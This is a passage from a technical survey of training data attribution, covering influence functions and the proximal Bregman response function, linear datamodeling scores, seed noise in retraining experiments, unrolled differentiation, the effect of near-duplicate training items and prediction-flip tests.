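The *solver error* comes from approximating the product of the inverse matrix and a gradient. Bae and colleagues used an iterative method called LiSSA, with 5,000 or 10,000 steps and five repeats.

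The table gives the sizes that Bae and colleagues found for some of their models. Sizes are comparable only within a row, because the outputs have different scales.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small fully connected network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
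| Small fully connected network, pictures of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, handwritten digits | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

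The warm-start gap was the largest part of the difference for the model trained on clothing pictures, the autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) and AlexNet, an image classifier. In AlexNet it accounted for almost all of the difference. The non-convergence gap was slightly larger than the warm-start gap for VGG13 and ResNet-20, two deeper image classifiers, and for the transformer, a small language model. The transformer trained for only ten epochs because it soon began to overfit. It was also the only model with a sizeable linearisation error.

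These distances alone don't show that the influence function handles the linear approximation well. Deleting one item out of thousands barely changes the average output, so an error can be close to zero on this scale and still be large relative to the deletion's effect. Bae and colleagues also made a better check by comparing the scores with each item's effect in the model that comes just before the linear approximation.

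They also varied how they trained a small digit classifier. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and a wider network reduced the linearisation error. A stronger penalty on large parameters reduced all five differences because it makes the loss closer to convex. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. These increases matter for explanations that remove a group of items.

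### The proximal Bregman response function

The model just before the linear approximation is the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nD_j(\theta)\;-\;\frac1nL(z_i;\theta)\;+\;\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training items, the second rewards a higher loss on item $i$, and the third penalises moving the parameters. The solution is therefore a network that fits item $i$ worse but otherwise stays close to the base network.

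The penalty $D_j$ is a *Bregman divergence*, which measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent. Let $\ell_j(u)$ be the loss on item $j$ when the network's output is $u$, and let $\tilde u_j$ be the base network's output. For a new output $u_j$,

$$D_j=\ell_j(u_j)-\ell_j(\tilde u_j)-\nabla\ell_j(\tilde u_j)^\top(u_j-\tilde u_j).$$

If the loss is half the squared error, the label cancels and $D_j$ is $\frac12(u_j-\tilde u_j)^2$. With squared error or cross-entropy, minimizing this term is equivalent to training the network on its own earlier predictions instead of the labels.

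Wherever training stopped, $D_j$ has its minimum value of zero at $\tilde\theta$, so its gradient there is zero. Its second derivative there is $J_j^\top A_jJ_j$, because the term for the network's own curvature is multiplied by the derivative of $D_j$ with respect to the output, which is zero at $\tilde u_j$. Averaging these second derivatives over the items gives $G$. The balance condition used to derive the influence function then gives a parameter shift of $\frac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$, exactly as in the repaired formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats the repaired formula as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation to the Hessian version. The formula is exact only for the rate of change as the item starts to lose weight, so the linearisation error remains.

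In the experiments, influence scores matched the PBRF closely. For a small fully connected network, Bae and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.974 with the PBRF and 0.032 with the effect of retraining. Across five kinds of network trained on handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF was between 0.81 and 0.99. The Spearman correlation varied more, with a low of 0.52 for LeNet, a small image classifier.

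Bae and colleagues also tested whether longer training explains the poor match between influence scores and warm starts. They continued training twice, once with the item and once without it, and took the difference between the two results. On four datasets, this difference had a Pearson correlation with the influence scores of 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for an ordinary warm start. Much of the mismatch therefore came from comparing a network that had trained for longer with one that had not.

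### Whether the substitute is good enough

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate the PBRF accurately, and that this is enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled items. They gave random labels to 10 percent of the images in a set of handwritten digits, then ranked the images by how much deleting each one was estimated to change the loss on that same image. The top 20 percent of the PBRF ranking contained over 80 percent of the wrong labels. Ranking by influence function also worked much better than inspecting images at random.

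This supports using the scores to find bad labels, but provides little evidence about how deleting an image affects other queries. A wrong label tends to produce a large residual, and hence a large gradient, whether or not retraining without the image would change much. The test compared the scores only with random inspection, so sorting the images by their loss might have worked equally well.

They also argue that the effect of extra training is a nuisance, so the influence function may be more useful than retraining where that effect causes the disagreement. This is convincing for the non-convergence gap, because someone who asks about a bank record doesn't want the answer to include the effect of another 100 epochs.

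It is less convincing for the warm-start gap. If the refused applicant asks what the bank would have decided without a certain record, they are asking about a model that was never trained on that record. The PBRF starts from a model that was, and keeps the new predictions close to that model's. In the two-item example, the PBRF gives no change, although retraining from scratch changes the prediction from 1 to 0.

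The PBRF also depends on the damping strength $\lambda$, which is chosen mainly to make the computation work. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than another solver, conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping for the two solvers, so they were approximating different quantities.

Sindlinger and colleagues agree that the usual repairs move the estimate away from the deletion effect, but they also consider the deletion effect a doubtful standard because it is sensitive to random variation in training and can miss the effects of groups. Averaging over training runs addresses the first problem and deleting groups addresses the second, so neither justifies replacing retraining with the PBRF when someone wants to know the effect of removal.

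Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions without assuming convexity. They start from *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the original training run step by step and calculates how a slightly lower weight on one item would have changed the final parameters. At each step, the curvature of the loss modifies the change carried over from earlier steps, and if the item is in the batch, its gradient adds to that change. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of unrolled differentiation after long training.

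Unrolled differentiation tends to work better than influence functions in experiments, but takes more computation. On the concrete-strength data, its predictions of the output distribution after removing a set of items were closer to the retrained models' outputs than the original models' outputs were. Because it begins at the original starting point, it accounts for part of the training history that the PBRF leaves out. But it extrapolates from a small change in an item's weight. In the two-item example, its estimate also goes to zero as training gets longer.

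### A different quantity or a poor approximation

Li and colleagues generalize this distinction. They use *specification mismatch* when two methods estimate different quantities, and *approximation error* when a method estimates its intended quantity inaccurately. A better algorithm can reduce approximation error but can't correct a specification mismatch.

Embedding similarity is the extreme case, because it has no approximation error at all for one training step that ignores the item's label. To derive this, keep the embedding $\phi$ fixed and let the model's output be $f_w(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$, where only the weights $w$ can change. Now take one gradient step on the loss $-f_w(x_i)$. The gradient of this loss is $-\phi(x_i)$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

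$$w'=w+\eta\,\phi(x_i),\qquad f_{w'}(x_q)-f_w(x_q)=\eta\,\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_q).$$

The change in the query's output is exactly the dot product of the embeddings times a constant. Dividing each step by the length of the item's embedding makes the change proportional to the cosine. Negative squared distance gives the same ranking as the dot product only if all the training embeddings have the same length.

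The label-free step effectively gives every item a residual of 1. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by searching for mislabelled photographs. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when wrong labels rank nearer the top. Embedding similarity scored 0.218, about the same as random order at 0.198. Adding information about how the training loss responds to each label raised the score to 0.337.

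To see how much the choice of quantity affects a ranking, they used a penalised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. This model has a unique minimum, so they could compute the effects of deletion and reweighting accurately. With 20,000 training items, they ranked 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 queries, changing one choice at a time. They repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network, whose loss is not convex, on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The table gives Kendall's tau for each pair of rankings.

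| Choice | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and raw class score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Change to the data | Deletion and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Change to the data | Deletion and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
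| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The hard margin is the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class. The soft margin always gives the same ranking as the loss, because it rises whenever the loss falls.

Comparing one step with the inverse Hessian is close to comparing gradient similarity with the influence function. On FashionMNIST, the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings put only about 52 percent of pairs in the same order, little better than chance. They agreed more at the top, sharing 38 percent of the items in their top 5 percent. Li and colleagues separately found that approximation error grows with the size of the change. For example, the inverse-Hessian ranking matched the result of re-optimising the model less closely as the extra weight on an item increased.

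On CIFAR-10, deleting items and giving them extra weight produced almost unrelated rankings, though the two agreed well on FashionMNIST. Incomplete training probably explains part of this. The comparison re-optimised the network from near its trained parameters. If the network had not reached a minimum, re-optimising would shift the query's loss in the same direction whether an item was deleted or given extra weight. That shift would give the two effects opposite signs after Li and colleagues aligned them, and the signs did match for only 5 to 11 percent of items. The near-zero correlations may therefore come largely from the non-convergence gap rather than from a real difference between deleting and reweighting.

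### What better curvature estimates can repair

For large networks, even $G$ takes too much computation to invert, so practical methods approximate it. One approximation ignores interactions between layers, leaving a separate block for each layer. *K-FAC* also treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs, which reduces each block to two much smaller matrices. *EK-FAC* keeps K-FAC's directions but corrects the curvature along each one.

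*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared these versions on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. It measured each version's linear datamodeling score (LDS), using about 5,000 retrainings for each setting. The full Hessian did best or about as well as $G$, followed by the separate blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences narrowed as training approached convergence, and all the methods did worse in deeper networks.

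A small curvature error sometimes caused most of the loss in LDS. After ten epochs, replacing the Hessian with $G$ caused only 3.5 percent of the total curvature error between the Hessian and K-FAC, but about 72 percent of the total loss in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, it caused only about 5 percent of the loss in LDS. This decrease is consistent with the mathematics, because the part of the Hessian that $G$ omits shrinks as the network fits its training items better.

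Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, used EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative solver, *ASTRA*. ASTRA needs hundreds of steps, while older iterative solvers may need thousands. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several trained networks often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the averaged scores had an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that the flattest directions are essential for good scores, and that stopping an iterative solver early acts as extra damping, mostly in those directions.

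This is consistent with the tiny solver errors that Bae and colleagues measured, because their LiSSA runs took thousands of steps, while EK-FAC accepts a larger error to save computation. LDS also tests something different from single deletions. It removes a large random part of the data, which changes the model more than deleting one item does, and it averages over training runs, which reduces the seed noise. A method can therefore have an LDS of 0.5 and still predict single deletions poorly.

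The benefit of EK-FAC's correction may also depend on the task. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models and checked whether high-scoring sentences contained the grammatical feature or fact that a query depended on. The correction did not clearly improve the results, so they used K-FAC.

A perfect solver would remove the solver error but not the other four differences, so the influence score would equal the linear approximation to the PBRF. Less damping would narrow the proximity gap but increase the linearisation and solver errors. Longer training would narrow the non-convergence gap. The warm-start gap would remain, because we can't tell from the curvature at the final parameters where training from the original starting point would have ended without the item. In the two-item example, the influence score is 0 even with an exact inverse Hessian, while the deletion effect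 is −1.

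## Retraining experiments: measured correlations and their noise

### Deleting one item at a time

The most direct test of a proxy is to delete one item at a time and retrain. Koh and Liang did this in 2017 with handwritten digits, deleting the training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image. For logistic regression, the predicted and measured changes in loss nearly matched. For a small convolutional network, the Pearson correlation was 0.86, but they continued training from the finished network instead of starting again, so this result leaves out the warm-start gap. Testing only images with extreme scores also makes a high correlation more likely.

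*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) cites it as part of the evidence that estimates from the best existing methods correlate only moderately with the results of retraining when the loss is not convex.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They took 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and picked 50 at random before computing any scores. They then trained one model on all the passages and one model without each of the 50, and repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. They measured each model's loss on 487 other passages, which served as the queries. Within a seed, all 51 models started from the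 same parameters and saw the passages in the same order. Deleting a passage left its batch with seven passages instead of eight.

*LoGRA* and *LoRIF* approximate influence functions with compressed gradients. LoGRA shrinks each layer's gradient by multiplying it with random matrices. LoRIF shrinks the gradient less but stores the result in a more compact form. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the average measured effects of the 50 deletions, calculated for each query and then averaged over the queries, was 0.365 for LoGRA and 0.397 for LoRIF. If scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of this size means that about 63 percent of pairs of passages are in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

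The 95 percent intervals extend only about 0.012 to either side, but they come from resampling the queries. All 487 queries share the same 50 deletions and the same models, so a different set of 50 passages could move both figures by more than 0.012. Li, Le and colleagues also favoured the methods by averaging each score over 50 trained models, which removes much of the randomness in the scores, whereas most users have one model. Even with this averaging, the scores left much of the ranking unexplained.

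### The linear datamodeling score

Few researchers can carry out thousands of retraining runs to learn about 50 items. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) gets more information from each run by removing many items at once. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, describe it as a practical replacement for thousands of single deletions.

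Suppose the bank has four records, and a proxy estimates that A raises the applicant's predicted probability of default by 4 points, B by 3 and C by 1, while D lowers it by 2. We draw random pairs of records, add up each pair's scores, and retrain on that pair alone.

| Records kept | Sum of scores | Probability of default after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 61% |
| A and C | 5 | 55% |
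| B and C | 4 | 57% |
| C and D | −1 | 50% |

The scores put the subsets in nearly the right order, with only the middle two swapped, so the Spearman correlation is 0.8. In general, for random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ and scores $s_i$ that are positive when an item raises the measured output, the LDS for one query is

$$\mathrm{LDS}_q=\text{Spearman}_{m}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_m}s_i,\;\; \bar m_q(S_m)\Big),$$

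where $\bar m_q(S_m)$ is the output for the query, averaged over several models trained on $S_m$. The reported figure is usually the average over many queries.

Li, Le and colleagues calculated it for GPT-2 small trained on a larger set of 232,585 passages. They drew 100 random halves of that set and trained five models on each. The times in the table cover scoring all 487 queries and exclude any preparation.

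| Method | LDS | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 210 seconds |
| Embedding similarity | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

*TrackStar* is a method related to LoGRA that adjusts and normalises gradients to help trace facts to their sources. The gradient dot product used gradients compressed to the same size as LoGRA's, but without a curvature correction. The rise from 0.058 to 0.312 is therefore due to LoGRA's rough approximation of the inverse Hessian. Compressing the gradients further, to a sixteenth of the storage, lowered LoGRA's score to 0.137.

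Embedding similarity did little better than chance. It was measured as the cosine between the last hidden states at each passage's final token, so the result covers only one of many possible embeddings. The LDS is also a harsh test for such a measure, because each random half contains over 116,000 passages, most of which are unrelated to the query but still get a nonzero cosine. Those cosines probably dominate the sum, so a few well-chosen neighbours at the top of the list hardly affect the result.

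The comparison leaves out *TRAK*, a widely used method that compresses gradients with random projections and usually combines several models. LoGRA uses the same basic design but needs less memory for its projections. The closest evidence on TRAK itself comes from image classifiers. Kreer and colleagues found that EK-FAC consistently scored higher than TRAK and gradient similarity on CIFAR-10.

Kreer and colleagues' own method matched EK-FAC there to within the margin of error. It avoids the Hessian by sampling many models close to the trained one and recording each model's loss on the training item and on the query. The item gets a strong score if the two losses tend to rise and fall together across these models. The method did worse than EK-FAC on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of drawing good samples.

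Scores from different experiments are hard to compare. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.394 in the table. Its experiment used a smaller collection of text (4,656 passages) and averaged the scores of ten models.

### Why removing half the data is a different test

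A high LDS doesn't imply that a method ranks single deletions well. A random half of the training set combines the effects of many thousands of items, so errors in individual scores can partly cancel in the sum. An explanation that names five records doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

The two tests also measure an item's effect with different training data around it. Each of the item's near-copies is missing from a random half of the data half the time, and the item matters more when they are missing. All of them remain when only the item is deleted. A method could therefore estimate the item's average effect across random halves correctly and still overstate the effect of deleting it from the full data.

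Li, Le and colleagues also ran an experiment more relevant to explanations, deleting the passages at the top or bottom of a ranking. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word fragment, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Deleting the 2,325 passages that LoRIF ranked highest for a query, about 1 percent of the data, raised the query's perplexity by 2.87, while deleting the same number from the bottom lowered it by 0.68. Both deletions shorten training equally, so the gap of about 3.5 must come from which passages were missing. Deleting just the top 128 raised perplexity by 0.87.

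The experiment covers only ten queries, with three seeds each, but the effects are large. A ranking that correlates weakly with retraining can still separate a group of helpful passages from a group of harmful ones. A few passages could produce most of the top group's effect, so the result doesn't show that each passage in it matters.

### How seed noise lowers a correlation

Even perfect scores would not reach an LDS of 1 if the retrained outputs contained noise. Vary and colleagues calculate how much this noise lowers the correlation, using a result that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

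Let $F(S)$ be the output after training on subset $S$, averaged over all possible seeds, and let $\sigma_F^2$ be its variance across subsets. This is the signal. Let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance that the seed adds to a single run. The average of $R$ runs then equals $F(S)$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. Because this noise is unrelated to the scores, it leaves the covariance between scores and outputs unchanged. But it raises the variance of the outputs from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. A Pearson correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations, so

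$$r_{\text{measured}}=\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise to signal, not the damping term. Vary and colleagues estimated it by retraining on hundreds of random halves of the training set, with 20 or 40 seeds for each. The median $\lambda$ over queries was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a language model on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question), and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. The table shows the correlation that would be measured in each case if the true correlation were 0.6.

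| Data | $\lambda$ | One retraining | Five retrainings | Twenty retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Much of the difference is probably because the image classifier started from random parameters, while the two language models started from a pretrained model. Spearman correlations shrink in nearly the same way as Pearson correlations. Vary and colleagues found that the Spearman and Pearson versions of the LDS differed by at most about 0.02 across 220 settings.

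Adding more random subsets does not remove this shrinkage, because every subset's output is still noisy. But two runs per subset are enough to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and subtract it. Using this correction, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The scores are also noisy because they vary with the trained model used to compute them. This noise lowers the correlation by a factor of the same form, with the number of models in place of $R$. Averaging scores over several networks therefore raises the LDS, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues saw with ASTRA.

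Seed noise can't explain most of the shortfall for GPT-2. If $\lambda$ was about 0.39 in the experiment of Li, Le and colleagues, then with five models per subset, correcting for seed noise would raise EK-FAC's score only from 0.394 to about 0.41. The rest must come from errors in the scores or from effects that are not additive. For an image classifier trained from scratch, a low LDS with one retraining per subset is much weaker evidence against the method.

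Whether to correct for noise depends on what one wants to predict. The corrected correlation shows how well the scores predict the average over many retrained models. But a bank that retrains once gets a single model, whose results are also affected by noise. On CIFAR-10, even the exact averages would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the results of single runs on random halves of the training set.

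### Why one item's effect is harder to detect

For a single deletion, the noise stays about as large but the signal nearly disappears. If the effects of items add up, training on random halves of $n$ items gives outputs whose variance is about $n/4$ times the variance of the effects of single items, because each item is in or out with equal probability. The ratio of noise variance to signal variance is therefore about $n/4$ times as large for single deletions as for random halves.

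Because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, a ratio of 3.43 becomes roughly 43,000 for single deletions. With one retraining per deletion and independent seeds, even a perfect proxy would show a correlation of about 0.005. The measured correlation would reach 90 percent of its true value only with about 180,000 retrainings per deleted image. These figures are rough, since effects do not add up exactly and a few unusual images have far larger effects than the rest, but they show that a near-zero correlation in a small test of single deletions is weak evidence against a proxy.

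Li, Le and colleagues used 1,024 passages, which gave each deletion a bigger share of the data, and shared seeds between the runs, which removed some of the noise. If random halves of their data had a ratio of 0.39, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 100 for single deletions. With 50 seeds, the measured correlation would then be about 58 percent of the true one. The true correlations are therefore probably higher than the measured 0.365 and 0.397, although sharing seeds should have narrowed the gap by an unknown amount.

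Averaging also hides changes in the spread of outputs, which the distributional view of Mlodozeniec and colleagues takes into account. Suppose that, over many training runs that include a certain record, the applicant's predicted probability of default averages 48 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point. Without the record, the average stays the same but the standard deviation is 4 points. The deletion effect is zero, but if the outputs are normally distributed and the threshold for refusal is 50 percent, the share of runs that lead to a refusal rises from about 2 percent to about 31 percent.

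A correlation with average effects would not reveal a training record whose removal changes the results of retraining runs without shifting their mean. Kreer and colleagues say their method measures the shift in the mean. To explain a yes-or-no decision, it may be more useful to measure how removing the record changes the share of runs on each side of the threshold.

### Replaying a run and starting a fresh one

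Sharing seeds between runs raises the question of what retraining without an item should mean. People use the term "exact retraining" for two procedures. One is a fresh run on the reduced data, in which the remaining items move up to fill the gap and form new batches. The other is a replay of the original run, with the same starting parameters, batches and random numbers, except that the removed item contributes nothing to its batch.

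*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) addresses requests to erase personal data from language models. Its system logs which items are in each batch, the random seeds and the step sizes. To delete items, it loads a copy of the model saved before training first used them, then repeats the training from that point with a zero-weight dummy text in place of each deleted item. The replayed models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, matched a separately run reference bit for bit.

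Using a model with about 160 million parameters, he compared replay with two alternatives. One dropped the deleted items from their batches without filling the gaps, and the other formed new, full batches from the remaining items. The table gives the straight-line distance between each resulting model's parameters and those of the replayed model.

| Items deleted, out of about 20,000 | Dropped from their batches | New full batches |
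|---|---|---|
| 20, used early in training | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, used midway | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, used late | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, spread at random | 3.24 | 3.19 |

Deleting 20 early items moved the parameters as far from the replay as deleting 1,013 random ones, so the distance seems to reflect how early the runs began to differ rather than how much data was missing. In the first alternative, the remaining items in theory contribute the same gradients as in the replay, so the gap probably began as tiny rounding differences from the changed batch size, which later training steps enlarged.

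These distances show only that the models differ. Two models with different parameters can make nearly the same predictions, and X did not measure how the choice affects predictions on particular queries. He also removed at least 20 items at a time, never just one.

Even a replay requires decisions about how to remove the item. If the loss is averaged over each batch, removing one of eight items gives the other seven more weight, whereas if it is summed, their weights stay the same. If removing an item empties a batch, skipping the update gives a different model from making an update with a gradient of zero, because common optimisers also use gradients from earlier steps.

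In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data by acting. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a training item as one use of one recorded action, and measures its effect by removing it and replaying the rest of training. The changed model then acts differently and collects different data, so the later batches change too. On two simulated walking robots, TracIn had an LDS of 0.06 and 0.14, while a method that followed the effect through later updates reached 0.19 and 0.22. Including the change in the collected data added almost nothing to the LDS.

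For the refused applicant, a replay shows what would have happened to this model, and a fresh run shows what another training attempt might produce. The two should nearly agree when averaged over many seeds, since a new seed shuffles the batches anyway. Li, Le and colleagues measured deletion effects by averaging replays, so their results should be close to averages over fresh runs. The choice between a replay and a fresh run matters most when someone retrains only once and relies on that result.

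### Differentiating through a fixed run

With every random choice fixed, the output depends only on the data, so a method can in principle predict it perfectly. Ilyas and Engstrom use this setting for their method *MAGIC*. They split the expected squared error of any prediction into the gap between the prediction and the average retrained output, which a better method can reduce, and the variance between seeds, which no method can reduce by using the data. Fixing the seed removes this variance.

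MAGIC then uses unrolled differentiation to estimate each item's effect. With plain gradient descent, it starts with the query's gradient at the end, $v_T=g_q(\theta_T)$, and goes backwards through the steps:

$$v_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,v_{t+1},\qquad \Delta_i\approx\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\eta_t\;v_{t+1}^\top g_i(\theta_t).$$

$B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of its summed loss. $v_{t+1}$ measures how a small change in the parameters just after step $t$ would alter the final output. TracIn uses a similar sum, but with the query's gradient at step $t$ in place of $v_{t+1}$, so it leaves out how later training strengthens or undoes the item's contribution.

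Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with the same seed. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the images removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

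Most of the usual gap therefore closes when a method follows the actual training run and the test repeats that run. The comparison somewhat understates TRAK and EK-FAC, which don't follow the run's batches and steps and so can't predict effects specific to one seed. They would probably do better against averages over seeds. The high scores also apply to small random deletions. MAGIC's LDS fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20 percent, because MAGIC still extrapolates linearly from a small change in the items' weights.

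The two-item example shows how badly that extrapolation can fail. With half the squared error as each item's loss, ten steps of size 0.1 bring the prediction on the second item to 0.65, and retraining without that item leaves the prediction at 0. The true effect is −0.65, but MAGIC's formula gives −0.39. After 50 steps, the true effect is −0.99 and the formula gives only −0.03. Someone looking for an explanation would want to find an item that alone determines a prediction, but tests with random subsets rarely depend on such items.

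The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an item's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom report that many standard training procedures are not smooth and need adjustment. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and apply the method from there, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

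Each query requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One such pass on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor and scored every training image. Running 487 queries would take the computation of 1,500 to 2,400 training runs, compared with the 2,550 runs that Li, Le and colleagues used to measure 50 deletions.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by sharing backward passes between queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. They choose a limited number of these combinations and estimate each query's scores from the results. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, their estimates were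 better than those from existing alternatives with the same number of passes. The estimates can be accurate only if the queries have related scores, since a few combinations can't capture hundreds of unrelated rankings.

### How near-copies hide each other

Even noise-free measurements would understate the role of repeated data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this with 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were 100 original records plus four near-copies of each, with one token of the answer replaced in each copy. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of the records.

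For every pair of records, they compared the average loss on one record for models trained with the other record and models trained without it. When the two records are the same, this difference is the record's *self-influence*, which shows how much training on a record helps the model predict it. They also asked each model the questions and used BLEU, a text-overlap score, to measure how closely its answers matched the originals.

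| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the original | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-copies had about a third of the self-influence of records without them, although the models reproduced their answers about five times as well. When a record was missing, the model usually learned nearly the same answer from its copies. In the case that Meeus and colleagues show in detail, the five largest influences on a record came from the record itself and its four near-copies.

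Deleting one such record from the full data would probably matter even less than these figures suggest, because the other four copies would still be there. In random halves, all four are missing about one time in sixteen, leaving the record as the only copy.

This also happens without artificial copies. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random halves of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and looked for images where the largest influence on the prediction barely exceeded the second largest. In the clearest case, an image had an influence of 0.6680 on its own prediction, and another training image that looks almost identical had an influence of 0.6681.

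## Prediction-flip tests: do the selected items change the answer?

When a training item has near-copies, deleting it alone may change nothing, so explaining a prediction often requires a group of items. In a *prediction-flip test* of such a group, a proxy ranks the training items for a query, and the researcher removes or relabels the top-ranked items, retrains the model and checks whether the predicted class changes. If it does, the group is a counterfactual explanation, even if the proxy's scores correlate only weakly with the effects of retraining over the whole dataset.

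Whichever proxy selects the items, queries close to the decision threshold flip easily, and removing larger groups flips more predictions. Each extra retraining also adds a chance that seed noise alone will flip the prediction. If this happens in 5 percent of retrainings, ten retrainings give about a 40 percent chance of at least one flip. A fair test therefore compares the proxy with random choice, using the same queries, group sizes and number of retrainings.

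### Changing a few labels in fairness data

Kim and colleagues made this comparison for 1,113 queries from seven datasets common in fairness research. The data cover topics such as credit, student performance, income and reoffending. Small neural networks with two hidden layers of 4 to 32 neurons each make a yes-or-no prediction for each person.

The method averages two rankings. It produces the first by replacing the network with a linear regression, in which each training label has a fixed weight in the query's prediction. Labels with larger weights rank higher.

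The second ranking compares the neurons that the training item and the query switch on. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network is a linear function of its input. Two people who switch on nearly the same neurons therefore get their predictions from nearly the same linear function. Let $b_k(x)$ be 1 if neuron $k$ is on for input $x$ and 0 if it is off, and let $d$ be the number of hidden neurons. The similarity is then

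$$1-\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big|b_k(x_i)-b_k(x_q)\big|.$$

If all neurons count equally, two records that agree on 56 of 64 neurons have a similarity of 0.875. Kim and colleagues instead give neurons in the earlier layer half as much weight as those in the later one.

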